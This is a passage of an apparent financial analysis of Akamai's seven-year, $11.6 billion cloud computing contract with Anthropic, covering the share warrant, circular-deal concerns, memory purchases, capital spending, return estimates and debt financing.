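| Akamai share price | Gain at $111.33 | Gain at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $619 million |
| $111.33 | $0 | $862 million |
| $150 | $299 million | $1,161 million |
| $200 | $686 million | $1,548 million |

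Anthropic profits from the warrant only if Akamai's share price rises above the exercise price of $111.33. If the exercise price were one cent, Anthropic would receive nearly the full value of the shares even if their price had fallen. The difference in value is smaller when the warrant has years left. By the Black–Scholes estimate in the previous section, the right to buy a share at $111.33 was worth about $54 when the share price was also $111.33. The right to buy it for one cent would have been worth about $111, or about twice as much.

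AMD has issued warrants to OpenAI and Meta. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) calculates that the two companies could pay $3.2 million for shares worth about $155 billion at AMD's early November price of about $484. They can't buy the shares yet, because none had vested by 26 September. But AMD still had to record a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion for the warrants in the third quarter, equal to about 8% of its revenue.

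The price targets reduce the value of AMD's warrants, since OpenAI and Meta may never get some of the shares. But once AMD's stock reaches a target, the customer gains almost the full price of each share it receives, including what the share was worth before the deal. At $600 a share, OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. OpenAI could sell them to pay for a large part of the GPUs, in which case other investors would in effect be paying AMD on its behalf.

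The warrant could not realistically pay for Anthropic's computing. The extra $9 billion of orders would earn Anthropic 4.6 million shares, and Akamai's share price would have to rise above $2,000 for the gain on those shares to cover the orders.

### The argument over circular deals

Orders are weaker evidence of demand if the supplier has paid its customers to place them. In October 2025, after AMD and OpenAI announced their deal, Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against overvalued companies, asked why the sellers kept subsidising the buyers if demand for computing was really unlimited.

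OpenAI's finances at the time gave the concern some support. RTÉ noted that it was not immediately clear how OpenAI would pay for the AMD chips. It cited media reports that OpenAI had taken in about $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and used up $2.5 billion in cash.

Circular deals can also spread losses, because a supplier that has invested in a customer loses both its investment and its future sales if the customer fails. Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent billions of dollars to young phone companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. The loans made sales look healthier than they were. When many of the phone companies went bankrupt, the manufacturers lost much of the money they had lent and the orders they expected.

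The main defence of these investments is that suppliers have always offered discounts and credit to win large customers. If the customer later earns enough from its own users to pay for the equipment, the investment does no harm and helps a good business grow sooner. Lucent's loans went bad because too few people wanted the phone companies' services at a price that covered their costs. Whether AI developers can avoid this depends on what their users will pay, and very little about that can be inferred from the structure of a chip deal.

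AMD's warrants also provide some protection against promises to buy that aren't kept, because OpenAI and Meta must take delivery of hardware to earn shares. That protection is weaker if they can sell shares earned from earlier orders to pay for later ones.

### How circular is the Akamai deal?

Akamai is not investing any cash in Anthropic, so it can't be paying for its own sales. AMD does invest in Anthropic, so a small part of what Anthropic pays Akamai could come from AMD and return to it if Akamai buys AMD processors for the servers.

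The warrant rewards Anthropic for spending more. By the estimate in the previous section, each additional order of $3 billion would earn it shares worth about $84 million, or 2.8% of the order. That is too little to justify buying computing it doesn't need, but it could persuade Anthropic to choose Akamai over another supplier with a similar price for computing it does need. The incentive would grow with Akamai's share price. At about $305 a share, Anthropic would gain 10% of each order's value by exercising the part of the warrant earned by that order.

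The incentive is also much stronger just below a threshold. Suppose Akamai's shares are at $150 and Anthropic has already ordered an additional $2.9 billion of computing. Ordering another $100 million would give it the right to buy 1.5 million more shares, for an immediate gain of about $60 million. That amounts to a 60% discount on the last $100 million, so Anthropic would have good reason to round up its order. An investor who saw the total reach exactly $3 billion should not take that last $100 million as evidence of demand. The effect on total orders is small, though, because there are only three thresholds.

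Anthropic earns these shares by making commitments, which Akamai also announces to investors. Anthropic could therefore earn shares in a good year by placing an optimistic order that it later couldn't pay for. Akamai's right to take the shares back makes this less attractive, but investors would already have reacted to the order.

Losses could spread from Anthropic to Akamai, but the warrant adds little to that risk. If Anthropic failed, Akamai would be left with billions of dollars' worth of servers and no main customer, whether or not it had issued a warrant. The larger danger is that so many suppliers depend on Anthropic. AMD would lose its investment in Anthropic at the same time, and Akamai would have to compete for new customers with every other company that had built data centres for Anthropic.

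### Why Akamai offered shares

Chanos's question applies to Akamai too. Server CPUs were so scarce in 2026 that Intel couldn't meet demand, so a company offering millions of them shouldn't have needed to give away equity. The warrant may reflect Akamai's weak bargaining position more than weak demand for CPUs. Akamai doesn't make CPUs and has to buy them in the same shortage. Anthropic was choosing between companies that could buy and run servers for it, and several had much more experience than Akamai in renting out computers on this scale.

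Leighton explained the warrant as a way to bring Akamai and Anthropic together. AMD gave a similar reason when it announced its warrants for OpenAI and Meta, saying both times that the aim was "to further align strategic interests". AMD's contract with OpenAI more directly describes the warrant as "a material inducement" to sign the supply agreement, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes.

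Leighton's explanation and the discount explanation can both be true. Anthropic's order pushed Akamai's shares up 22%, and without a warrant all of that gain would have gone to Akamai's shareholders. The warrant lets Anthropic share in the gains its own business causes, which is a reasonable request from a very large customer.

Cape Fear Advisors suggests that Akamai granted the warrant in return for the length of Anthropic's commitment rather than its size. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month, roughly nine times the monthly average of the Akamai contract, and gets no shares. The SpaceX arrangement runs on ninety-day terms, and either company can end it after the first three months.

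Two deals are weak evidence for this, and Akamai's $1.8 billion contract of May 2026 counts against it. That contract also lasts seven years, reportedly with the same customer, but apparently included no warrant, so a long commitment alone was probably not enough to get shares from Akamai. The September order was more than six times as large, which may have given Anthropic the leverage to ask for shares.

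This argument depends on the report that Akamai had never put a warrant in a cloud deal. BriefTea's *Anthropic signs huge $11.6bn cloud deal with Akamai* repeats the claim, citing The Next Web. The claim is probably correct, at least for sizable warrants. US-listed companies generally have to report a private issue of shares or warrants equal to 1% or more of their stock, so a warrant half as large as the first part of Anthropic's should have appeared in a filing, though a much smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

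Bourne, the Emarketer analyst whom KSL quotes, read the stake as a sign of confidence, which is nearly the opposite of Chanos's view. The warrant is too weak as evidence to settle the disagreement. Investors will learn more from how Anthropic uses the servers. If Anthropic uses their full capacity and orders more at a price close to what other customers pay, the incentive will have mattered very little.

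## Building the capacity: data centres, servers and memory

Akamai needs tens of thousands of new servers, possibly more than a hundred thousand, to earn the full $1.7 billion a year from Anthropic. It has to find data centre space and power for them, buy the components and get the first servers running before Anthropic is likely to owe anything. By early November 2026, it had contracted for all the space and power and secured about 70% of the components.

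### From empty rooms to the first payment

Space and power come first because they can take the longest to arrange. The 10 million to 40 million vCPUs that Akamai may be supplying would fill about 38,000 to 152,000 servers of 256 vCPUs each. On the rough assumption that each server draws 1 kilowatt when busy, the servers would need 38 to 152 megawatts, and cooling might add a fifth. The GPUs that AMD agreed in July to supply to Anthropic will draw 2 gigawatts, more than ten times as much.

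CPU servers are also easier to house than GPU servers. A rack of the newest GPUs can draw over 100 kilowatts and usually needs liquid cooling, while a rack of CPU servers might draw 15 kilowatts, which many existing data centres can cool with air. Akamai could therefore choose from more buildings than it could for the GPU cluster in its $200 million contract.

Landlords often lease out data centre space before they have finished the building or connected it to the grid, so a signed lease doesn't guarantee that the space is ready. Lincoln gives no figure for how much of Akamai's space was usable in November.

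Akamai then has to order processors, memory, disks and network equipment, which Jabil, a US electronics company, will probably assemble into servers. StockStory's *Why Jabil (JBL) Stock Is Trading Up Today* (2026) notes that Jabil was already Akamai's contract manufacturer under a 2019 agreement. A contract manufacturer fits the parts together and runs each finished server under load to find faulty ones. A single missing part can hold up a server, so having 70% of the components may not be enough to finish 70% of the servers.

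Technicians at the data centre mount the servers in racks, connect them to power and the network, and install the software. If they worked at an even pace from October 2027 to the end of 2028, they would have to install between 580 and 2,300 servers a week.

A large customer normally runs its own tests before it accepts a batch. Anthropic might, for example, start thousands of sandboxes at once to see whether the disks and network can keep up. Payment would presumably begin once the batch passed.

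### What the $5.5 billion covers

Akamai has given only a total for the capital expenditure. Novaknown says it covers servers, memory, networking equipment and the surrounding infrastructure, but gives no amount for each. Only the memory that Akamai authorised Jabil to buy has a published price, about $1.7 billion. If all of that memory is for Anthropic, it makes up 31% of the total, and the other $3.8 billion would have to pay for processors, circuit boards, disks, network equipment, racks, installation and any further memory.

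The total probably excludes most of the rent and all of the electricity, which companies usually treat as running costs. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run and cool 38,000 to 152,000 servers would cost roughly $32 million to $128 million a year.

The 70% of components described as "secured" could include parts that Akamai has received, parts it has ordered and parts that a supplier has only reserved for it. Few can have arrived by early November, since Akamai planned to pay for the first large purchase during the fourth quarter. The remaining 30% is exposed to shortages and price rises, though the contract's pricing adjustment passes at least some of the extra cost on to Anthropic.

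### Capital spending in 2026

The Anthropic purchases make the fourth quarter of 2026 unlike any earlier quarter. The first-quarter figure in the table below comes from VectorShift, a software company that publishes summaries of earnings calls. The third-quarter figure and the forecasts come from Lincoln, and the second-quarter figure is the full-year forecast minus the other three quarters.

| Period | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue |
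|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $206 million | 19% |
| Second quarter | about $347 million | about 32% |
| Third quarter | $464 million | 41% |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | $2,445–2,645 million | more than 200% |
| Full year (forecast) | $3,462–3,662 million | about 80% |

About $1.7 billion of the fourth-quarter spending is for the Anthropic contract. The remaining $745 million to $945 million is 1.6 to 2 times Akamai's total spending in the third quarter. Much of this remainder is probably for the $1.8 billion contract from May, on which Akamai had planned to spend about $700 million in the second half of the year.

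After the $1.7 billion, Akamai will have about $3.8 billion left to spend on the September agreement. Spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, that comes to $475 million a quarter, slightly more than Akamai's total capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Akamai will probably spend most of this in 2027, because it has to buy the servers before bringing them into service during 2028.

### One purchase of $1.7 billion or two?

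Akamai disclosed two sums of about $1.7 billion each on 24 September. The first was an increase in its 2026 capital expenditure to buy memory and other components ahead of time, and the second was an authorisation for Jabil to buy memory. KSL, Novaknown and StockStory do not say whether the sums overlap. KSL and Novaknown introduce the Jabil purchase with "separately", which could mean that it comes on top of the first sum or only that Akamai described it elsewhere in the filing.

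Two separate purchases would cost $3.4 billion in total. Akamai can't be planning to pay for both in 2026, because it forecasts total capital spending of at most $2.645 billion in the fourth quarter.

The full-year forecast is also consistent with only one $1.7 billion sum. According to LatestLY, an Indian news site that labelled its own story as needing further research, Akamai expected in May to spend about 40% of its 2026 revenue on capital expenditure. That would be about $1.8 billion. Subtracting $1.7 billion once from the November forecast leaves $1.76 billion to $1.96 billion, close to the May plan.

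But Jabil could deliver some or all of the memory in 2027. Novaknown explains that Akamai has to pay for the memory when it receives it, so a later delivery would delay the payment. Akamai might then buy $1.7 billion of components in 2026 and $1.7 billion of memory in 2027.

The 70% figure fits this reading fairly well. If components made up nearly all of the $5.5 billion, 70% of them would cost about $3.8 billion, and two purchases would account for $3.4 billion of that. If there was only one purchase, Akamai must have ordered or reserved about $2 billion more in processors and other hardware by November. It could easily have done so, since it had been working on the deal since at least September and had good reason to hurry.

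The two sums may not be identical, because the first includes "other" components and the second is for memory alone. If both round to $1.7 billion, the other components cost at most about $100 million, which would be plausible if Akamai bought almost nothing but memory in advance.

The two figures probably describe mostly the same spending, since Akamai announced them on the same day, they are the same size, and both are largely or entirely for memory. The project's total cost is about $5.5 billion in either case. By September, Akamai had promised to spend 31% of that total if the figures describe one purchase, or 62% if they describe two.

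Jabil's shares rose 4.8% on the news before giving up part of the gain. StockStory notes that the filing doesn't disclose how much of the $1.7 billion Jabil will keep. Jabil will probably keep only a small part, because a contract manufacturer that buys parts for a customer passes most of the money on to their suppliers.

### If the memory goes unused

Akamai has to pay for the memory even if Anthropic never uses it. Novaknown reports that Akamai also warned of possible carrying and disposal costs. Carrying costs include storage, insurance and the interest Akamai could have earned on its money. At 4% interest, $1.7 billion would earn $68 million a year.

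Disposal could be much more expensive. If Akamai had to sell the memory for 40% less than it paid, it would lose $680 million. It could also make a profit if prices had risen, but that is less likely in the circumstances that would force it to sell. Demand from AI companies helped push memory prices up, so if Anthropic stopped paying because that demand had collapsed, prices would probably fall just as Akamai was trying to sell.

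Akamai could use only a little of the memory in its other servers. It expected total capital expenditure in 2025 to be about 20% of revenue, or $840 million, and the memory order alone costs twice that. Memory also fits only servers designed for its generation, so modules stored for several years may be of little use in new machines.

The contract's pricing adjustment probably wouldn't compensate Akamai for parts it no longer needs. Akamai might be able to claim damages if Anthropic broke the contract, but probably not if the contract ended because Akamai failed to deliver.

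### Why Akamai bought the memory early

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of almost every computer. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. They also stack DRAM chips to make the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to an AI accelerator. Micron has said that a gigabyte of this memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When the manufacturers make more of it, they have less capacity for the memory in CPU servers, and a new factory takes years to build.

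Memory prices began rising steeply in late 2025. Reuters reported in November that Samsung had raised its price for a 32 GB module of DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, from $149 in September to $239. A server with 256 vCPUs and 4 GB of memory per vCPU needs 1,024 GB, or 32 of these modules, which would have cost about $4,800 in September and $7,600 in November.

In February 2026, Akamai raised its capital spending forecast for the year by about $200 million because hardware, especially memory, had become more expensive, according to VectorShift. First-quarter spending was about a fifth below forecast, partly because components cost less than Akamai had feared and partly because it moved some purchases to the second quarter.

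In May, Kachwala of Reuters linked Akamai's weak profit forecast to the sharp rise in memory prices across the industry. Leighton told Reuters that some component prices had "gone up quite a bit" but that Akamai was in a good position to get the parts it needed.

Buying memory a year early costs Akamai about 4% in lost interest, so it saves money if prices rise by more than that in the meantime. But Akamai may have been more concerned about supply than price. It can't finish the servers without memory, and each month of service at the full rate brings in about $142 million in revenue.

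Memory is especially important if Anthropic uses the servers to run sandboxes, as is likely, because sandboxes occupy memory even while they wait for the model. If Anthropic reserved 2 vCPUs and 8 GB for each sandbox, as in Amazon's training runs, it would need 4 GB per vCPU. The table shows how much memory Akamai could buy for $1.7 billion at three prices. The lowest is close to Samsung's November 2025 price, and the others are two and four times the lowest.

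| Price per GB | Memory bought | Sandboxes at 8 GB each | Memory per vCPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | 227 million GB | 28 million | 6–23 GB |
| $15 | 113 million GB | 14 million | 3–12 GB |
| $30 | 57 million GB | 7 million | 1.5–6 GB |

The last column uses the estimated range of 10 million to 40 million vCPUs for the contract, which would be enough for 5 million to 20 million sandboxes with 2 vCPUs each. At $15 per GB, this order could supply most or all of the memory those sandboxes need, but at $30 per GB it might supply only part of it. Akamai has not published the price it paid or the amount of memory it ordered.

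Better software could get more use out of the available memory. DeepSeek achieved a 21.2% saving in a test, which would be worth about $360 million on $1.7 billion of memory. Most of the benefit would go to Anthropic, which could run more sandboxes on the capacity it is paying for anyway.

### Two late contracts

Supply-chain and data centre delays affected two of Akamai's smaller cloud contracts and moved about $30 million of revenue into 2027. In Lincoln's account of the November call, McGowan didn't name the contracts or say which parts or buildings were late. The sum is small beside Akamai's total revenue but more than a quarter of what its cloud infrastructure business earned in the third quarter.

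The $1.8 billion contract may be one of the two. The Next Web reported $20 million to $25 million for its fourth quarter, so even if all of that slipped, at least $5 million of the $30 million in delayed revenue would have to come from another contract. The length of the delays is hard to infer. At full rates, the $1.8 billion contract and the robotics contract would together earn about $102 million a quarter, so $30 million would be less than four weeks of service. If both were only starting up, it could be most of the quarter.

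McGowan said Akamai had resolved the problems. Leighton compared them to a punch list, the small jobs a builder has to finish before the owner accepts the work. That suggests the equipment was mostly in place and needed corrections. Akamai is the only source for this, but investors can soon check part of it, because the third of its large cloud deals is due to start producing revenue before the end of the year.

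These delays are a poor guide to how late the Anthropic project will be. Akamai had only months to prepare for the earlier contracts, but it has more than a year before its first service for Anthropic begins. Akamai can also put CPU servers into use in batches, so if one landlord is late, it can start elsewhere.

The causes matter more than the $30 million because Akamai also depends on landlords and component makers for the new project, and needs far more from them. It plans to spend $5.5 billion, nearly seven times what it expected to spend on the May contract. With more buildings and suppliers, at least one is more likely to be late, and Intel was already warning of further trouble meeting demand for server CPUs.

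A delay would also cost more. If Akamai planned to add capacity evenly from October 2027 to the end of 2028, delaying the whole schedule by a month would reduce its 2028 revenue from Anthropic by about $110 million. A three-month delay would reduce it by about $330 million, from $990 million to $660 million. If each batch of servers has its own seven-year term, Akamai would still eventually collect the full $11.6 billion, but during the delay it would be paying rent on rooms that were not yet generating revenue.

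## What Akamai expects to earn and how it pays for the build-out

Akamai expects to earn about 13% a year after tax on the large cloud contracts it signed in 2026. The Anthropic agreement makes up about four fifths of their value. A late start would reduce the return even if Anthropic eventually paid the full $11.6 billion.

### The November estimates

In November, McGowan gave estimates for the year's contracts as a group, not for Anthropic's alone. The table's first column of figures comes from Lincoln. The second shows recent company-wide figures for comparison, including a second-quarter margin from StockStory's *Akamai’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

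| Measure | Contracts signed in 2026 | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | about $2.2 billion, at full capacity by the end of 2028 | about $4.45 billion (2026 forecast) |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | about 75% | 37.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | about 30% | 25% (third quarter of 2026) |
| After-tax internal rate of return | about 13% | – |
| Average annual adjusted return on invested capital | 15% | – |

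Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. A margin of 75% means Akamai expects to spend 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on running the service, which would be about $414 million a year for the Anthropic contract. Electricity might account for $32 million to $128 million of this, based on the estimate in the previous section. The rest would cover data centre space, staff and network connections.

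This margin is so high because it excludes the price of the servers. The operating margin includes it through depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. "Non-GAAP" means that Akamai departs from standard US accounting rules, mostly by leaving out costs such as share-based pay. Under the standard rules, Akamai's operating margin in the second quarter was 7.3%, down from 14.5% a year earlier, StockStory reports.

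Depreciation explains nearly all of the gap between the 75% EBITDA margin and the 30% operating margin. If Akamai spreads $5.5 billion evenly over seven years, depreciation is $786 million a year, or 47% of the contract's average annual revenue of $1.66 billion. That leaves a margin of 28%, close to Akamai's 30% estimate for the whole group. The contracts are therefore only slightly more profitable than Akamai's existing business, although their EBITDA margin is twice as high.

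The internal rate of return accounts for when money is spent and received. It is the interest rate at which a bank deposit equal to the investment could make the same payments as the project and end up empty. Return on invested capital is a simpler measure. It is after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested, so it depends heavily on how a company measures that money. A 30% margin on the Anthropic contract would give about $500 million of profit a year, or $393 million after the 21% US federal tax. That is 7% of the original $5.5 billion, but 14% of the equipment's average value as it depreciates from $5.5 billion to zero. Akamai probably calculated its 15% with something like the second method.

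### A model of the Anthropic contract

A simplified model shows how Akamai could earn a return of about 13%. Suppose Akamai spends the whole $5.5 billion at the start and Anthropic pays $1.66 billion a year for seven years. At a 75% margin, Akamai keeps $1.24 billion a year after running costs. The table treats the $5.5 billion as a deposit earning 13% a year, from which Akamai withdraws $1.24 billion at the end of each year.

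| Year | Balance at start | 13% return | Cash from the contract | Balance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 billion | $0.72 billion | $1.24 billion | $4.97 billion |
| 2 | $4.97 billion | $0.65 billion | $1.24 billion | $4.38 billion |
| 3 | $4.38 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.24 billion | $3.70 billion |
| 4 | $3.70 billion | $0.48 billion | $1.24 billion | $2.94 billion |
| 5 | $2.94 billion | $0.38 billion | $1.24 billion | $2.08 billion |
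| 6 | $2.08 billion | $0.27 billion | $1.24 billion | $1.11 billion |
| 7 | $1.11 billion | $0.14 billion | $1.24 billion | about zero |

Akamai receives $8.7 billion in total, $3.2 billion more than it spent. It needs about 4.4 years of full payments to recover the price of the equipment, so it would lose money if the contract ended before then and Akamai found no other use for the servers.

If the revenue starts a year later, Akamai still receives $8.7 billion, but the return falls to about 10%. Other changes have effects of a similar size:

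| Change to the model | Pre-tax return |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Revenue starts a year later | 10% |
| Equipment costs 10% more and Akamai bears the whole increase | 10% |
| EBITDA margin is 70% | 11% |
| The first part of the warrant counts as a $168 million cost at the start | 12% |
| Akamai sells the servers after seven years for 10% of their cost | 14% |
| Anthropic renews for three years at half the price | 15% |

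The contract's pricing adjustment makes the third row less likely. Akamai has no comparable protection against delay, as far as the published terms show.

The model leaves out tax. If Akamai deducted the equipment's cost evenly over seven years and paid 21% tax on the remaining profit, the return would fall from 13% to about 10.5%. But US law now lets companies deduct the full price of most new equipment immediately. A company with enough other profit to use the full deduction would still earn 13% after tax, because the government in effect pays 21% of the cost and later takes 21% of the proceeds. Akamai's profits are far too small to use $5.5 billion of deductions at once, so its return would probably be between 10.5% and 13%.

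Akamai will also spread its spending over time. If it pays $1.7 billion at the end of 2026, $2.8 billion in mid-2027 and $1 billion in mid-2028, and Anthropic's payments build up on the delivery schedule assumed earlier, the pre-tax return is about 12%. Spending later raises the return, but the slow build-up of revenue cancels out the gain.

Akamai's own figure of 13% after tax is a little higher than the estimate from this model for Anthropic. The smaller contracts may earn more, or Akamai may be counting some value for the servers after the contracts end. McGowan told investors that many of the other large deals under discussion offer significantly higher returns because the customers want less capacity or shorter terms. Anthropic seems to have used its size to get a low price.

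### What the servers are worth after seven years

Large cloud companies usually depreciate servers over five or six years, so seven years is long, though a CPU server can last that long. If Akamai used six years for the Anthropic servers, depreciation would rise to $917 million a year and the operating margin would fall to about 20%. In the seventh year there would be no depreciation and the margin would rise to 75%. The cash flows would be the same, so the internal rate of return before tax would not change.

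Renewal could matter more. Akamai will have recovered the cost of the equipment by 2034, so it could accept a much lower price and still make money. At half the original price, it would receive about $830 million a year and keep half of that after running costs. Three such years would add roughly two percentage points to the return. But Anthropic would have other choices by then. A new server might do several times as much work with the same electricity, and Akamai would have to pay for more repairs on the old ones. If the new machines were cheap enough to run, Akamai might do better to scrap the old servers and reuse the space and power.

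The memory could keep some resale value, but only if servers in 2034 still use the same type. In the model's base case, the servers are worth nothing after seven years, which is a cautious but plausible assumption.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Akamai expects Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS) revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2027, up from roughly $425 million in 2026. It expects total revenue to grow by 17% to 22% in 2027, ignoring changes in exchange rates, to between $5.2 billion and $5.4 billion. For 2028, it expects total revenue of more than $7 billion, not counting any of the $9 billion expansion. That would require growth of at least 29% in 2028, compared with 6% in the third quarter of 2026.

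Akamai probably needs some business it has not yet signed to reach its 2028 target. The midpoints of the 2027 forecasts imply about $4.1 billion from security, delivery and everything else outside CIS, around 2% more than in 2026. If that total grows at the same rate in 2028, it will reach $4.2 billion, and CIS would need to bring in at least $2.8 billion to meet the target. The contracts signed in 2026 will provide less than $2.2 billion because they will still be building up in 2028. Smaller cloud customers might add $500 million or $600 million if they keep growing quickly. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps faster growth in security or new contracts worth several hundred million dollars each.

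McGowan said profit margins could reach their lowest point in the first half of 2027, about one percentage point below the level of late 2026, because Akamai has to pay for data centres before the servers in them generate revenue. He expects lease accounting to lower margins by another one or two points in 2027 without affecting cash. This is probably because US accounting rules generally spread the total rent evenly over a lease from the day the tenant gets the space, even if the landlord charges little or nothing in the first months. If both effects fell in the same period, the non-GAAP operating margin would drop from 25% to 22% or 23%.

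Between August and November, Akamai lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from a range of $4.445 billion to $4.530 billion to a range of $4.440 billion to $4.465 billion. The midpoint fell by $35 million, and the two late cloud contracts account for about $30 million of that.

### Selling notes at zero interest

Akamai had $4.616 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026. Much of this came from convertible notes it sold in May, less than two weeks after announcing the $1.8 billion contract. It first planned to raise $2.6 billion but sold $3.5 billion of the notes. Akamai's law firm, WilmerHale, says in *Akamai Announces Closing of Upsized $3.5 Billion Offering of Convertible Senior Notes* (2026) that this was the largest sale in US history of zero-coupon convertible notes, which pay no regular interest.

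Half of the notes fall due in May 2030 and half in May 2032, when investors get their money back, or more if Akamai's shares have risen enough. Akamai set the conversion prices at $201.41 for the 2030 notes and $190.81 for the 2032 notes, when its shares were trading at $141.34. Investors give up interest for a chance to profit from a large rise in the share price. Ordinary debt of the same size at 5% would cost Akamai $175 million a year.

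The notes could also dilute shareholders, but the dilution is limited because Akamai must repay the original $3.5 billion in cash and can use shares only for the amount above that. At a share price of $250, that extra amount would be about $965 million, or 3.9 million shares. Akamai also bought a hedge from banks to offset some or all of the extra amount.

The notes were meant mainly to pay for the expansion of the cloud business, but Akamai set aside about $350 million to buy back shares. It bought a total of 3 million shares in the second quarter, at an average price of $134.54. In September, it gave Anthropic the right to buy almost exactly that number at $111.33 each under the first part of the warrant.

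Akamai's banks loosened a condition of its credit agreement to make room for the new debt. Akamai's 8-K of 18 May 2026 reports that they raised the maximum consolidated leverage ratio to 4.75 for the tests at the end of June and the end of September. This ratio generally compares a company's debt with its yearly EBITDA, and lenders can demand repayment if it exceeds the agreed limit.

Akamai probably needed most of that room. Its notes total about $7.4 billion, including those sold in May 2026, about $1.5 billion from the 2025 sale, $1.15 billion due in 2027 and roughly $1.3 billion due in 2029. Adjusted EBITDA in the second quarter was $416 million, or $1.66 billion a year, so the ratio of debt to EBITDA is about 4.5. Without the May 2026 notes, it would have been 2.4. The banks may calculate debt and EBITDA differently, for example by subtracting some of Akamai's cash from its debt.

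### Will the cash last?

Akamai's next large debt repayment, $1.15 billion of notes, is due on 1 September 2027, shortly before it plans to start serving Anthropic. In 2025, Akamai intended to repay the notes with part of the proceeds from that year's note sale. Lincoln reports that it now plans to repay them mainly from its own cash, as with the expansion, and may raise more money.

A rough budget for July 2026 to December 2027 shows why Akamai might need to. The budget uses adjusted EBITDA as a generous estimate of operating cash flow, follows the spending schedule from the staged version of the model, and keeps other capital expenditure in 2027 at its 2025 level.

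| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of June 2026 | $4.6 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA at the second-quarter rate | +$2.5 billion |
| Extra EBITDA from new cloud revenue in 2027 | +$0.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure in the second half of 2026 | −$3.0 billion |
| Anthropic equipment in 2027 | −$2.8 billion |
| Other capital expenditure in 2027 | −$0.8 billion |
| Repayment of the 2027 notes | −$1.15 billion |
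| Left at the end of 2027 | about zero |

The budget excludes tax and further share buybacks, which would worsen the result. However, Akamai might postpone some equipment purchases until 2028 or get more time to pay suppliers. If it bought only half of the remaining Anthropic equipment in 2027, it would finish the year with about $0.9 billion. That would still be a small reserve for a company with more than $6 billion of other notes outstanding, so some new borrowing before 2028 seems quite likely.

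Akamai's position should improve in 2028, when Anthropic's payments become substantial. But the 2030 notes will fall due before Akamai has recovered the cost of the equipment from the contract. If deliveries follow the schedule assumed earlier, Akamai will have collected about $2.5 billion after running costs by May 2030, less than half of what it spent. It will need to repay the notes with money from its older businesses or borrow again.

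### How the shares moved

Akamai's shares jumped 22% on the evening of 24 September. By the next morning, Moadel reports, the gain had shrunk to 15%, with the shares at $127.49. A fund of cloud computing shares rose 2% and the wider US market less than half a percent, so investors were reacting to Akamai's news rather than to a general rise in the sector. Despite the much larger order, the price was still about 10% lower than on the day in May when Akamai priced its notes.

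The rise in Akamai's share price from about $111 to $127.49 added roughly $2.4 billion to the company's market value. Under the simplified model, this contract alone does not justify that increase. If investors want a 9% return on such a project, seven annual payments of $1.24 billion are worth about $6.3 billion at the start, which is less than $0.8 billion above the $5.5 billion equipment cost. The $9 billion expansion might add another $0.6 billion if it went ahead on similar terms.

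The rest of the increase must have come from other hopes, such as a profitable renewal or similar contracts with other customers. Investors may also have decided that Akamai's old business was worth more as a way into AI computing, or they may have overreacted to a very large headline number. One morning's trading isn't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

Akamai's November results were no great surprise. Adjusted third-quarter earnings were $1.77 a share, above the $1.67 that analysts expected (Wallace, 2026, *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results*). The company forecast fourth-quarter earnings of $1.50 to $1.70 a share, and the $1.60 midpoint was slightly below the analysts' average of $1.63 (Kearing, 2026, *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Q4 2026 Earnings Guidance*).

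### The cases for and against

Rising demand could help Akamai. Jacob Bourne of Emarketer told Reuters that investment in infrastructure to support agents would keep growing despite concerns about their possible harms. Akamai also has a seven-year commitment, which few cloud companies get from a customer before building. If the forecasts hold, the 2026 contracts will earn about $660 million a year in non-GAAP operating profit, compared with about $1.1 billion for Akamai's whole business now.

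Moadel's main concern is that Akamai spends the $5.5 billion before the revenue arrives and that its margins may shrink in the meantime. Nordqvist worries more broadly that suppliers of AI computing are taking on more of the financing and more of the risk that demand will fall short. Akamai fits that description because it has borrowed billions of dollars and will own servers it bought for one customer.

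The two arguments are compatible because strong demand for agents would help Akamai find other tenants if Anthropic left, but wouldn't help if a landlord finished a building a year late. Over the next two years, a delay is also more likely than Anthropic's departure, and at a 10% return it would leave Akamai with very little reward for the risk.

### Dependence on one customer

At its full rate, the September contract would provide about 24% of Akamai's annual revenue, assuming a total of $7 billion. The May contract would raise Anthropic's share to about 27%, if Bloomberg's sources were right that Anthropic is the customer. Akamai's thousands of security and delivery customers would still bring in most of its revenue, but its profit would depend on Anthropic much more than its revenue would.

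Suppose Akamai has $7 billion of annual revenue and a 25% operating margin, for an operating profit of $1.75 billion, and Anthropic stops paying under the September contract. Akamai loses $1.66 billion of revenue a year. It can save perhaps $0.1 billion on electricity by switching off the servers, but the lease costs and depreciation continue, so operating profit falls to about $0.2 billion. Akamai would have more cash coming in than that profit figure suggests, because depreciation is not a cash payment, but it would still have to repay its notes.

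Akamai would probably earn less from renting the servers to others if other AI companies were cutting back too, and it could recover little in damages from a customer that had run out of money. Anthropic's ability to pay for everything it has ordered therefore matters as much to Akamai's shareholders as any of the margins in the November forecast.

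## How the deal fits Anthropic's computing commitments

As of November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing. The $11.6 billion Akamai contract is 1.3% of that total. It is expected to bring Akamai $1.7 billion a year, which equals 2.5% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Nearly $900 billion, stretching to 2045

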